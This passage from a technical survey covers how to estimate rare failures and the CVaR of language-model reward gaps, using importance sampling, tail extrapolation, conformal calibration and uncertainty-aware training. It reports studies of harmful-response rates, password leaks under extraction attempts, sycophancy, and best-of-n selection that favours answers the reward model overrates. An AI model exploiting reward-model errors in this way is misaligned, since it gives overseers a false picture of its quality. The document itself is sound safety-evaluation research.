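The estimated probability of a failure is the sum of the failures' weights divided by n. If q produces the failure of −100 in one answer out of ten, each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 contains about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that figure. Ordinary sampling would need about 11 million answers for the same precision. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failing answer that p can produce.

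The same weights go into the CVaR formula. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, give it for losses. For gaps it becomes

CVaR estimate = v − (1/(αn)) Σ wᵢ (v − Gᵢ)₊

where v is the weighted VaR, the lowest gap at which the weights of all gaps at or below it add up to at least αn.

Suppose the deployed model has a gap of −100 with probability 0.00001, −2 with probability 0.01, and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.001 the true CVaR is −2.98. Let q produce the three gaps with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, giving them weights of 0.0001, 0.025 and about 1.98. In a typical sample of 1,000 from q, the hundred gaps of −100 have a total weight of 0.01, so the cumulative weight, counted from the worst gap, reaches αn = 1 among the gaps of −2. So v = −2, and the estimate is −2 − 100 × 0.0001 × 98 = −2.98, with a standard error of about 0.09. An ordinary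 sample of 1,000 from the deployed model would give an estimate of −2 about 99% of the time and −100 otherwise.

Deo and Murthy prove that, with their choice of q, the sample size needed to estimate CVaR grows more slowly than any power of 1/α, instead of roughly in proportion to 1/α. Their proof requires a loss that depends fairly smoothly on a vector of numbers, so it doesn't cover text.

### When the weights mislead

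A language model generates a response token by token, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If p exceeds q by just 5% at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000, and one such response can dominate the estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about e^K samples, where K is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. With a divergence of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens, K is 10 and estimation takes about 22,000 samples.

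Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate two causes of error in an estimated failure probability:

variance / (true probability)² = (1/n) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

Here s is the share of samples from q that are failures, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by their squared mean. Raising s shrinks both terms, but this does not help if D grows faster. D is zero when q makes every failing response more likely by the same factor.

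D can be very large even when its estimate from the sample is zero. Suppose the failure comes in two kinds, each with probability 0.000005 under p, and q produces the first kind in one answer out of ten and the second in one out of ten million. Nearly every sample of 1,000 answers from q then contains only the first kind of failure. These failures all have the same weight, so the sample estimate of D is zero, although D is actually about 250,000, and the estimated failure probability is half the true value. In the rare sample where the second kind appears, its weight of 50 makes the estimated probability about 5,000 times too high.

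Evaluators often check their weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low when a few weights dominate. In this example, it would be perfect for the observed failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues use it as rough feedback and warn that it can't show that q covers failures nobody has seen.

### Importance sampling on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that each of five safety-trained models would respond harmfully to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). A judge model classified responses as harmful or not, so the results are harm probabilities, not reward gaps.

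They began with brute force, drawing 10,000 random responses to each request. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful response, first when the model always picks the most probable token and then among the 10,000 samples.

| Model | One deterministic response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
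| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with these brute-force estimates. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples. They also estimated rates of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination for two models on 20 harmless but leading questions per trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer trait, sycophancy.

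The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. A brute-force estimate of 10⁻⁴ rests on one harmful response in 10,000, which is compatible with any true probability from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful responses. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 samples are too few to check them.

Liu, Didier and colleagues tested the method independently on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Its average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Estimates from their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. This method samples only from the deployed model. At intervals during generation, it groups the partial responses, copies those in sparse groups, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights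 to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups waste samples. On one story-writing prompt, the best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while a version that grouped responses only by toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

These error figures are rough. For illegal goods, the reference probability of 0.0025 comes from about 25 harmful responses, so it has a relative standard error of 20%.

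The methods differed more clearly when Liu, Didier and colleagues reused the samples from one story prompt for a broader definition of failure. With the original toxicity threshold, the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 3%. When the threshold was lowered so that milder stories also counted, its estimate was 58% too low, because the samples contained too few of the milder failures. The weighted ensembles' errors stayed between 1% and 14%. This matters for CVaR because the evaluator doesn't know the threshold v in advance and can't use samples that contain only catastrophes to find where the worst twentieth of outcomes begins.

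Accurate reference values for much rarer events exist only when the events are simple. Yang, Mittal and colleagues mainly estimated the probability that a particular token appears in a response, which they could check down to 10⁻⁹ using the model's own token probabilities. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, their method needed 128 samples per estimate after they had prepared the sampling distribution, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two models with similar failure rates.

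### Extrapolating from the worst observed scores

Importance sampling requires an evaluator to produce many failures on purpose. This is a minor concern when the model's text stays on a test server, but a serious one when the model is an agent that can act. Extrapolation avoids the need for deliberate failures by giving every prompt a continuous risk score that measures how close the model came to failing.

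Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability P that a prompt produces the undesired behaviour and use the score ψ = −log(−log P). They take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment prompts, ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

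On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log P by the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has P = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has P = 0.01, −log P has halved, so the forecast is P = 0.1 for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 0.32 for the riskiest in 100,000. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples and allows three shapes of tail. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

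They checked the forecasts by drawing small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 from the same pool. Most tests used prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, with P defined as the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders.

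A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured P by repeated sampling, counting any response that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In both tests, the deployment prompts came from the same source as the evaluation prompts, and no forecast went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set.

Angell and colleagues instead used the observed distribution of harm probabilities, without fitting a tail. If Q is a prompt's harm probability, then the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds a level τ is

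1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ

They had a model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and found that innocent rewording could change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's harm probability went from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. Estimates from 30% of the rewrites predicted the risk on the other 70% well. But the split was random, so rewrites of the same request could fall on both sides. The formula also can't predict a prompt riskier than any in the evaluation set.

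### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied why the straight-line forecast fails and then trained models to make it more accurate. They split its error for the highest deployment score into parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder

T, the rank term, is noise from fitting a line to a few random scores. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor, and with ten scores it makes the forecast too high on average. C, the curvature term, comes from a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too high if the highest scores grow more slowly than the line and too low if they grow faster. G, the occupancy term, arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. The remainder is small for some tails but can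 be as large as the rank term for others, including those that fall as a power of the score.

Under-prediction also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

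Their training method repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, makes the forecast from the evaluation set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error on the deployment set. A model could satisfy this objective by becoming predictably dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a bad outcome rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies only the parts of each update that would lower a risk score.

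They built two tasks in which the evaluation set usually lacked the most dangerous kind of input. In a password game, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a secret from users who tried to extract it. Each password had 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts. In a gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error shrank on new tasks. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast afterwards, based on its errors on the training tasks.

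| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to lower risk directly | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training for predictability | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, with correction | About 75 | 52 |

In the gridworld, predictability training alone did no better than ordinary training for higher returns, which reached 26 with the correction. In the password game, predictability training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks.

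That large drop complicates the result, because the forecast error also shrinks when the scores are closer together. In a harder version of the game, the error became 185 times smaller, but after Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the change in spread, the factor was 0.20, so the forecast had become worse. They treat the adjustment as a diagnostic because other ways of making it would give different values. A gentler version, designed to keep the scores near their original level and spread, reduced the error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the adjustment. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 both before and after the adjustment, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

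They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered only the first token of a reply. A model could lower such a score by leaking the password later in its answer. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer continuations from each of the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of scored tasks for training, so it is useful mainly when a developer will make many later forecasts from small evaluation sets.

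### What a reward gap would require

None of these studies measured a reward gap. A harm probability does not measure how bad each harmful response is, and it involves no reference response. To estimate the CVaR of the gap by importance sampling, an evaluator would need a sampling distribution that favours responses with low gaps, which are not the same as harmful responses. For example, a useless reply to a question the reference answers well has a low gap but harms nobody. The distribution would also have to cover all gaps from the threshold v down, including milder shortfalls.

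If the evaluator samples the selected response from q and the reference response independently from the reference model, only the selected response needs a weight. For the pooled tail, the evaluator puts the weighted gaps from all prompts into one CVaR formula. Weighted ensemble sampling applies to the gap more directly, because it already uses a numerical score and its final weights work for any threshold.

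Best-of-n is harder because the model's token probabilities aren't enough to compute the probability that it returns a given response. That also depends on how the response ranks against the other candidates. Drawing all n candidates from q solves this, but the weight is then a product of n ratios and varies far more.

The evaluator could extrapolate by fitting a line to the logarithm of the share of gaps below each level. If the tail is straight on that scale and the gap falls by d with every tenfold drop in probability, CVaR is d/ln 10 below VaR. In the example that opened this section, the ordinary gaps are normally distributed, with about 1% of them below −2.33 and 0.1% below −3.09. A line through those two points gives a VaR of −4.6 and a CVaR of about −5 at α = 0.00001. The true CVaR is −100, and the estimate is far off because the catastrophe is a different kind of failure from the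 ordinary bad answers that determine the line.

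## How errors in the reward model distort the tail

The previous sections assumed that every gap was measured without error. In practice, the scores come from a learned reward model, whose errors do not shrink as the test set grows. A million test prompts would give a precise estimate of the CVaR of the proxy gap, but that estimate could still be far from the CVaR of the true gap.

### How far an average error can move CVaR

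Let G be the true gap, Ĝ the proxy gap, and ε the average size of the difference between them, E|Ĝ − G|. The two mean gaps can differ by at most ε. The limit for CVaR is looser:

|CVaR_α(Ĝ) − CVaR_α(G)| ≤ ε/α

This follows from the reweighting formula. For any permitted weights ξ, the reweighted means E[ξĜ] and E[ξG] differ by at most E[ξ|Ĝ − G|], which is at most ε/α because no weight exceeds 1/α. Each CVaR is the lowest reweighted mean of its own gap, so the two CVaRs also differ by at most ε/α.

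With an average error of 0.2 points, the mean gap can be off by up to 0.2 points, CVaR at 0.1 by up to 2, and CVaR at 0.01 by up to 20. CVaR can be off by the full amount if all the errors fall in the tail. Suppose a reward model puts the worst of the twenty gaps used earlier at −2 instead of −4 and gets the other nineteen right. The average error is 2/20 = 0.1, and the mean gap also rises by 0.1. But CVaR at 0.1 rises from −3 to −2. This 1-point change is the maximum possible, the average error divided by the tail fraction (0.1/0.1).

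Other patterns of error do much less harm. An error of the same size on every gap shifts CVaR by that amount. Independent errors that average zero can only lower CVaR or leave it unchanged, for the same reason that averaging over raters never lowers it. If the gaps are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and these errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, ε is 0.4 and the bound allows a change of 4 points, but CVaR at 0.1 only falls from −1.76 to −1.96. Errors that favour bad answers, such as a high score for a fluent falsehood, are the ones to worry about because they take those answers out of the tail.

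An evaluator who knows the root-mean-square error s can instead use the limit s/√α, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example with normal errors, this limit is 1.6 points, still far more than the actual change of 0.2.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, provides some evidence on the size of real errors. They trained ten scoring layers on one shared language model, using the same preference data, and compared the ten scores on pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark.

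| Category | Average variance of one response's score | Average variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two scores of a pair were independent, the difference would have about twice the variance of a single score. It has much less, so taking the gap removes most of the disagreement among the scorers. The rest still matters in the tail. On safety prompts, the remaining variance of 1.56 means a typical error of 1.25 points, so CVaR at 0.1 could be off by as much as s/√α, or about 4 points. This estimate uses disagreement as a proxy for error, so it misses any mistake that all ten scorers share. They may share many because they all compute their scores from the same frozen network.

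### When the selecting model also does the scoring

Suppose an evaluator tests best-of-n by using the first candidate as the reference response and measuring the gap with the reward model that picked the winner. The winner scores at least as high as every candidate, including the reference, so the proxy gap is never negative. With n = 4, the reference wins a quarter of the time, so CVaR is zero at any tail fraction up to 0.25 and positive at larger ones.

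This would also be true of a reward model that assigned scores at random. With such a model, best-of-n would be no better than a single sample, and the true gap would behave much like the gap between a model and itself. With n = 16 and normal true rewards, the true gap's CVaR at 0.1 would be about −2.4σ, while the proxy gap would have no lower tail.

Drawing the reference response separately helps only a little. The proxy scores it above all n candidates with probability 1/(n + 1), so with n = 16 only about 6% of proxy gaps are negative. If the true and proxy rewards are both normal within each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, CVaR at 0.1 is about −0.2 under the proxy but −1.5 under the true reward. The proxy also inflates the mean gap from 0.88 to 1.77. Reinforcement learning against a reward model causes a milder version of the same problem, because training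 also favors responses that the reward model scores too high.

The simplest remedy is to select with one reward model and evaluate with another. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, the errors that influenced the selection don't inflate the evaluation. Reward models trained on similar preference data probably share some errors, though, so a good result from the second model is weaker evidence than it looks.

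Human ratings on held-out prompts avoid this because the raters had no part in the selection. Ratings are expensive, so people may rate only some of the responses. Besides those with the worst proxy gaps, they need to rate a random sample of the rest. Rating only the worst gaps would catch false alarms but miss the bad answers with high proxy scores, which are the ones that best-of-n promotes. The ratings in the random sample need extra weight to account for the responses that weren't rated. People should also rate the responses that the system selects, since the reward model's scores may match human ratings on typical responses but not on the selected ones.

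Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that are particular to each one. If the errors of each pair of scorers have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten has 55% of the error variance of one, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 50%. DARC also uses the spread among scorers as a sign that an answer is risky.

### Preference data settle order better than size

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give the wrong CVaR, because CVaR depends on the sizes of the gaps. Large gaps are the hardest to measure from comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a gap of −5 wins about 1 comparison in 150, and one with a gap of −8 wins about 1 in 3,000. If the reference won 100 comparisons out of 100, either gap would be plausible. Sriraman and Block point out that the number of comparisons needed to fit Bradley–Terry scores can grow exponentially with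 the largest reward. Most preference datasets have only one or a few judgements per pair, so the reward model largely extrapolates the size of a gap in the far tail from other pairs.

An increasing transformation of the reward keeps every pair of responses in the same order, but it can reverse the CVaR ranking of two systems. Suppose Systems C and D each fall short of the reference on one prompt out of ten, a different prompt for each system, and match it on the other nine.

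| | Selected response | Reference response | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.1 after squaring every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 0 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| System D | 4 | 6 | −2 | −20 |

System D has the better tail with the original scores, but System C does when the scores are squared. Squaring non-negative scores does not change the winner of any comparison, the win rate, or the responses that best-of-n would pick. Squaring also reverses the ranking by mean gap, so the weakness is not limited to tail criteria. However, the tail depends more heavily on the large gaps, whose sizes are the least certain.

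Bradley–Terry rules out squaring the scores in principle, because squaring would change the predicted chance that System D's response wins from 12% to about two in a billion, and repeated comparisons of that pair would soon show which figure was right. This protection depends on how well the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and how good the data are. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking, since it multiplies every CVaR by that number.

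An evaluator can test a ranking by transforming the rewards in a few plausible ways and recomputing the gaps. Transforming the gaps themselves is a weaker test, because if one system's gap is at least as high as the other's at every quantile up to α, no increasing transformation of the gaps can reverse the CVaR ranking. System D meets this condition with the original scores but still loses when the scores are squared. The evaluator can also report the CVaR of σ(G), which is the average chance of beating the reference in the worst cases. The uncertain sizes of large negative gaps hardly affect this figure, because σ(−5) and σ(−8) are both close to zero, but it no longer distinguishes a bad answer from a disastrous one.

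The scale can also differ between prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that text with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical work. Some evaluators would divide each gap by the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards on the same prompt, but this changes which prompts make up the tail. Suppose a spelling question has a gap of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a question about drug doses has a gap of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. After division the gaps are −5 and −2, so the spelling question becomes the worse case. That is an improvement if the difference in spread is an accident of the reward model, but a serious mistake if it reflects how much the answers differ in quality.

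If each response's score is its rank among many reference responses to the same prompt, no increasing transformation of the reward can affect the result, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. But a catastrophic answer then gets the same bottom rank as a merely poor one.

### Calibrating machine scores against human scores

Chen and colleagues avoid the question of scale by using the machine score only to decide which responses to accept and using human scores to set the cut-off. Their method, conformal distortion risk control, uses a harm score as the loss, so the bad tail is the upper one. They take the CVaR of the human harm score, not of a reward gap.

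1. Collect a set of calibration prompts, sample several candidate responses to each, and get a human and a machine score for every candidate.
2. For a trial cut-off λ, keep the candidates whose machine score is below λ, and record the worst human score among them. If no candidate remains, the system declines to answer and the recorded score is zero.
3. Compute the CVaR of these worst scores across prompts and add a margin for sampling error, 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence.
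4. Choose the highest λ for which this upper limit, at that λ and every lower one, stays within the target.
5. In deployment, return only responses whose machine score is below the chosen λ.

Raising λ can only add candidates, so it never lowers the worst human score, which is why a single cut-off is enough. Any response the system picks from the accepted set is at least as good as the worst one in it.

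As the number of calibration prompts grows, the chance that the true CVaR of the human scores stays within the target becomes at least 95%. This guarantee requires bounded human scores and new prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. It holds regardless of how well the machine score tracks the human one. The researchers also offer two more cautious versions that hold at any sample size, one of them based on the DKW inequality.

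To save computation at deployment, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling responses until one passes. The calibration counts a prompt as a refusal if none of its limited set of candidates passes, so it doesn't strictly cover an answer found after a longer search.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. The "human" scores came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity model, rather than from people. The machine scores came from three copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed subsets of the data, and their rank correlations with the "human" scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest for testing, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

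All three versions of the method kept the CVaR on the test prompts within the target at every correlation. The version based on standard errors came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per accepted response, and its advantage over the cautious versions was greatest at the smallest tail fraction. The number of samples needed fell as the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.78, so a poor machine score meant drawing more samples but did not make the tail worse. This may not hold with real raters, because the simulated rater and the machine scorers were versions of the same network.

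The method could be adapted to the reward gap by using the human-rated shortfall from the reference, (−G)₊, as the loss and returning the reference response where the system now refuses. Returning the reference makes the gap zero, so the calibration would keep the CVaR of the gap above a chosen negative floor. People would have to rate several candidates and a reference response for every calibration prompt.

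### Training that allows for uncertain rewards

Calibration filters the model's answers without changing the model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan instead change the training, so that the model moves less towards responses whose rewards are uncertain. Risk again means the probability, over noisy reward models, that the tuned policy does no better on average than the reference model, so it concerns the mean reward gap rather than its CVaR.

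In a simulation with three possible responses, the one with the lowest true reward also had the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes appeared to be the best. Training that ignored the noise made the policy worse than random choice in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for training that accounted for it.

In their theory, the estimated reward is the true reward plus normally distributed noise. For a small update in a fixed direction, the risk is

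Φ(−m/s)

where m is the expected gain in that direction, s is its standard deviation across reward models, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The safest update has the highest ratio of gain to standard deviation. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a penalty on moving away from the reference model, weighted by the covariance of the reward errors, achieves this. The proof covers only updates too small to bring any response's probability down to zero, and the researchers acknowledge that training a full language model goes beyond that.

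*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, multiplied the usual KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. Besides the GPT-2 test described earlier, the researchers trained two other models with scores from three commercial or open language models. They ran each method 80 times for each pairing of trained model and scoring model. The table gives the share of runs that ended at or below the reference.

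| Model | Scorer | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The average true reward over the runs did not differ significantly between the two methods in any pairing. For Mistral-7B with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the averages were 33.09 and 33.06, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference between 36% and 7%. The paper reports all six reductions as significant, but with 80 runs per method, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.2 for the three smallest. The evaluation was also not independent of the training, because both used the same scorers' ranges for each response. Training used a random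 point in the range, and evaluation used the midpoint as the true reward.

The newer experiments fix this by using a separate reward model as the true reward. They test RAPO, which subtracts a weighted average from each reward, divides the result by that reward's variance, and keeps the ordinary KL penalty. Each run trained on one of twenty scorers and used the other nineteen to estimate the variance. The table shows the share of runs that ended at or below the reference, at three limits on the KL divergence. "Penalty" is an established alternative that subtracts a tenth of the variance from the reward.

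| Model | Method | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Penalty | 16% | 20% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | RAPO | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Penalty | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAPO | 7% | 6% | 5% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the model that ordinary training moved furthest from the reference failed to improve on it nearly two-thirds of the time. The scorers agreed with people on only 58.6% of held-out pairs, which helps to explain the high failure rates. The researchers estimate that they can resolve differences of about 6 percentage points for Pythia and 10 for Qwen. The reductions on Qwen are well above that limit, but on Pythia only the one at the largest divergence is.

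The variance estimate has to be reasonably good. With five scorers instead of twenty, RAPO's risk on Qwen rose to between 14% and 22%, still far below the risk with ordinary training. In a simulation with only three scorers, allowing for the estimated variance gave a higher risk (5.2%) than ignoring it (3.4%).

### How the proxy's top scores produce bad answers

Best-of-n uses only the top of the proxy's range, so an error there matters far more than its effect on average accuracy suggests. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a formula for this. Let u be a response's proxy quantile among all responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that quantile. Then the mean true reward of best-of-n is

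V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winner's quantile. At n = 64, about 47% of winners come from the top 1%. The formula depends only on ranks, so rescaling the proxy does not change it.

Suppose the true reward equals u up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it, because the top 1% of scores belong to worthless answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The table compares best-of-n with the reference model's average true reward on the same prompt, which is 0.49.

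| n | Winners that are worthless | True mean gap | True CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 | −0.47 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.41 | −0.49 |

The proxy gap would keep rising throughout. The defect lowers the average true reward of a random response by only 0.01, so an ordinary test of the reward model would probably miss it.

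Whether the highest scores are reliable depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals a bounded true reward plus an independent error. With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of a good answer, and V(n) keeps rising. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, V(n) levels off. If very large errors are even more common, as in a Student-t distribution, an extreme score is almost always due to error, and V(n) eventually falls to the average true reward of a random response. A stronger correlation between proxy and true reward delays this fall but does not prevent it. If errors vary most for bad answers, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

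Divergence penalties don't necessarily prevent this in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the usual KL penalty can fail when extreme proxy rewards are common enough, and propose a stricter penalty based on Rényi divergence.

On real data the problem was rare. Gui and colleagues used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, with known correct answers, for five tasks and thirteen reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. For three reward models on this set, accuracy began falling at n = 2 and was down 8 to 17 percentage points by n = 32. Another, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate at n = 2 and had lost 6 points by n = 32.

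The researchers then used half of each dataset to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by 9 points in the six bad combinations and by just under 1 point overall. The accuracy of the top eighth scored 0.98 at predicting where a cap would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, so the tail measure was not clearly a better predictor. Unlike ordinary ranking accuracy, though, it shows which values of n are at risk. A set of 32 responses can't show what would happen with 1,000, because a defect in the top 0.1% affects only about 3% of selections at n = 32.

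Capping n this way requires responses with known quality. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use only the proxy scores and adjust the selection rule for each prompt:

1. Sample N candidates and scale their proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. From the top √N scores, estimate how heavily responses crowd towards the maximum.
3. If few do, weight the candidates by an exponential function of their scores, which strongly favours the highest.
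4. If many do, move towards a linear weighting, which favours the highest only mildly.
5. Pick a candidate at random according to these weights.

At a typical strength setting of 0.1, the exponential rule gives a score of 1 about 150 times the weight of a score of 0.5, while the linear rule gives it 1.8 times the weight. Hsu and colleagues derive the choice of weighting from an upper bound on the loss in true reward. The bound contains the gain in proxy reward and a penalty for distorting the reference distribution. They call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", although that term usually refers to rare but extreme values.

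They tested the method on two mathematics datasets and a set of multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of best-of-n often peaked and then declined. A fixed linear weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the linear weighting and did not decline afterward. It behaved similarly on a chat dataset where a second reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers warn that the crowding estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

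The scores alone can't show whether a large group of high-scoring answers is excellent or the reward model has overrated them. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores, without correctness labels, scored only 0.36 as a predictor of where a cap would help. They used a different statistic from Hsu and colleagues and lacked the data to run Best-of-Tails itself, so their result casts doubt on that method but doesn't refute it.

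Both studies judge success by the mean true reward, not the CVaR of the gap. In the example with the worthless top 1%, the cap would be about 10 if chosen for the mean, where the CVaR is slightly lower than with no selection, and 4 if chosen for the worst tenth.

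## Why the average and the tail can rank two methods differently

In the best-of-n example with the worthless top 1%, ten candidates gave a higher mean gap than four, but a lower CVaR. A faulty reward model caused that disagreement. Two methods can also change places when the evaluator measures every gap perfectly, because the mean gap combines the tail with everything outside it:

mean gap = α · CVaR_α + (1 − α) · (average of the other gaps)

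A method can lose a lot on the few outcomes in the tail and still have the higher mean, because it gains a little on each of the many outcomes outside the tail.

### Two methods that change places

Suppose Method A has a gap of +1 on 90% of prompts and −3 on the other 10%. Method B has a gap of +0.4 on 95% and −0.5 on 5%. The mean gaps are 0.6 for A and 0.355 for B. At α = 0.1, every gap in A's tail is −3, so its CVaR is −3. B's tail is half −0.5 and half +0.4, so its CVaR is −0.05.

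A leads by an average of 0.6 points on the best 90% of outcomes and trails by an average of 2.95 points on the worst 10%. Its overall mean is therefore higher by 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 2.95 = 0.245 points.

To find where the ranking changes, write each CVaR as a function of α. Once α exceeds 0.1, A's tail holds all of the −3s and some of the +1s. Each −3 is 4 points below +1, and the −3s make up a share 0.1/α of the tail. The same reasoning applies to B once α exceeds 0.05, with a drop of 0.9 points:

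CVaR_α(A) = 1 − 0.4/α

CVaR_α(B) = 0.4 − 0.045/α

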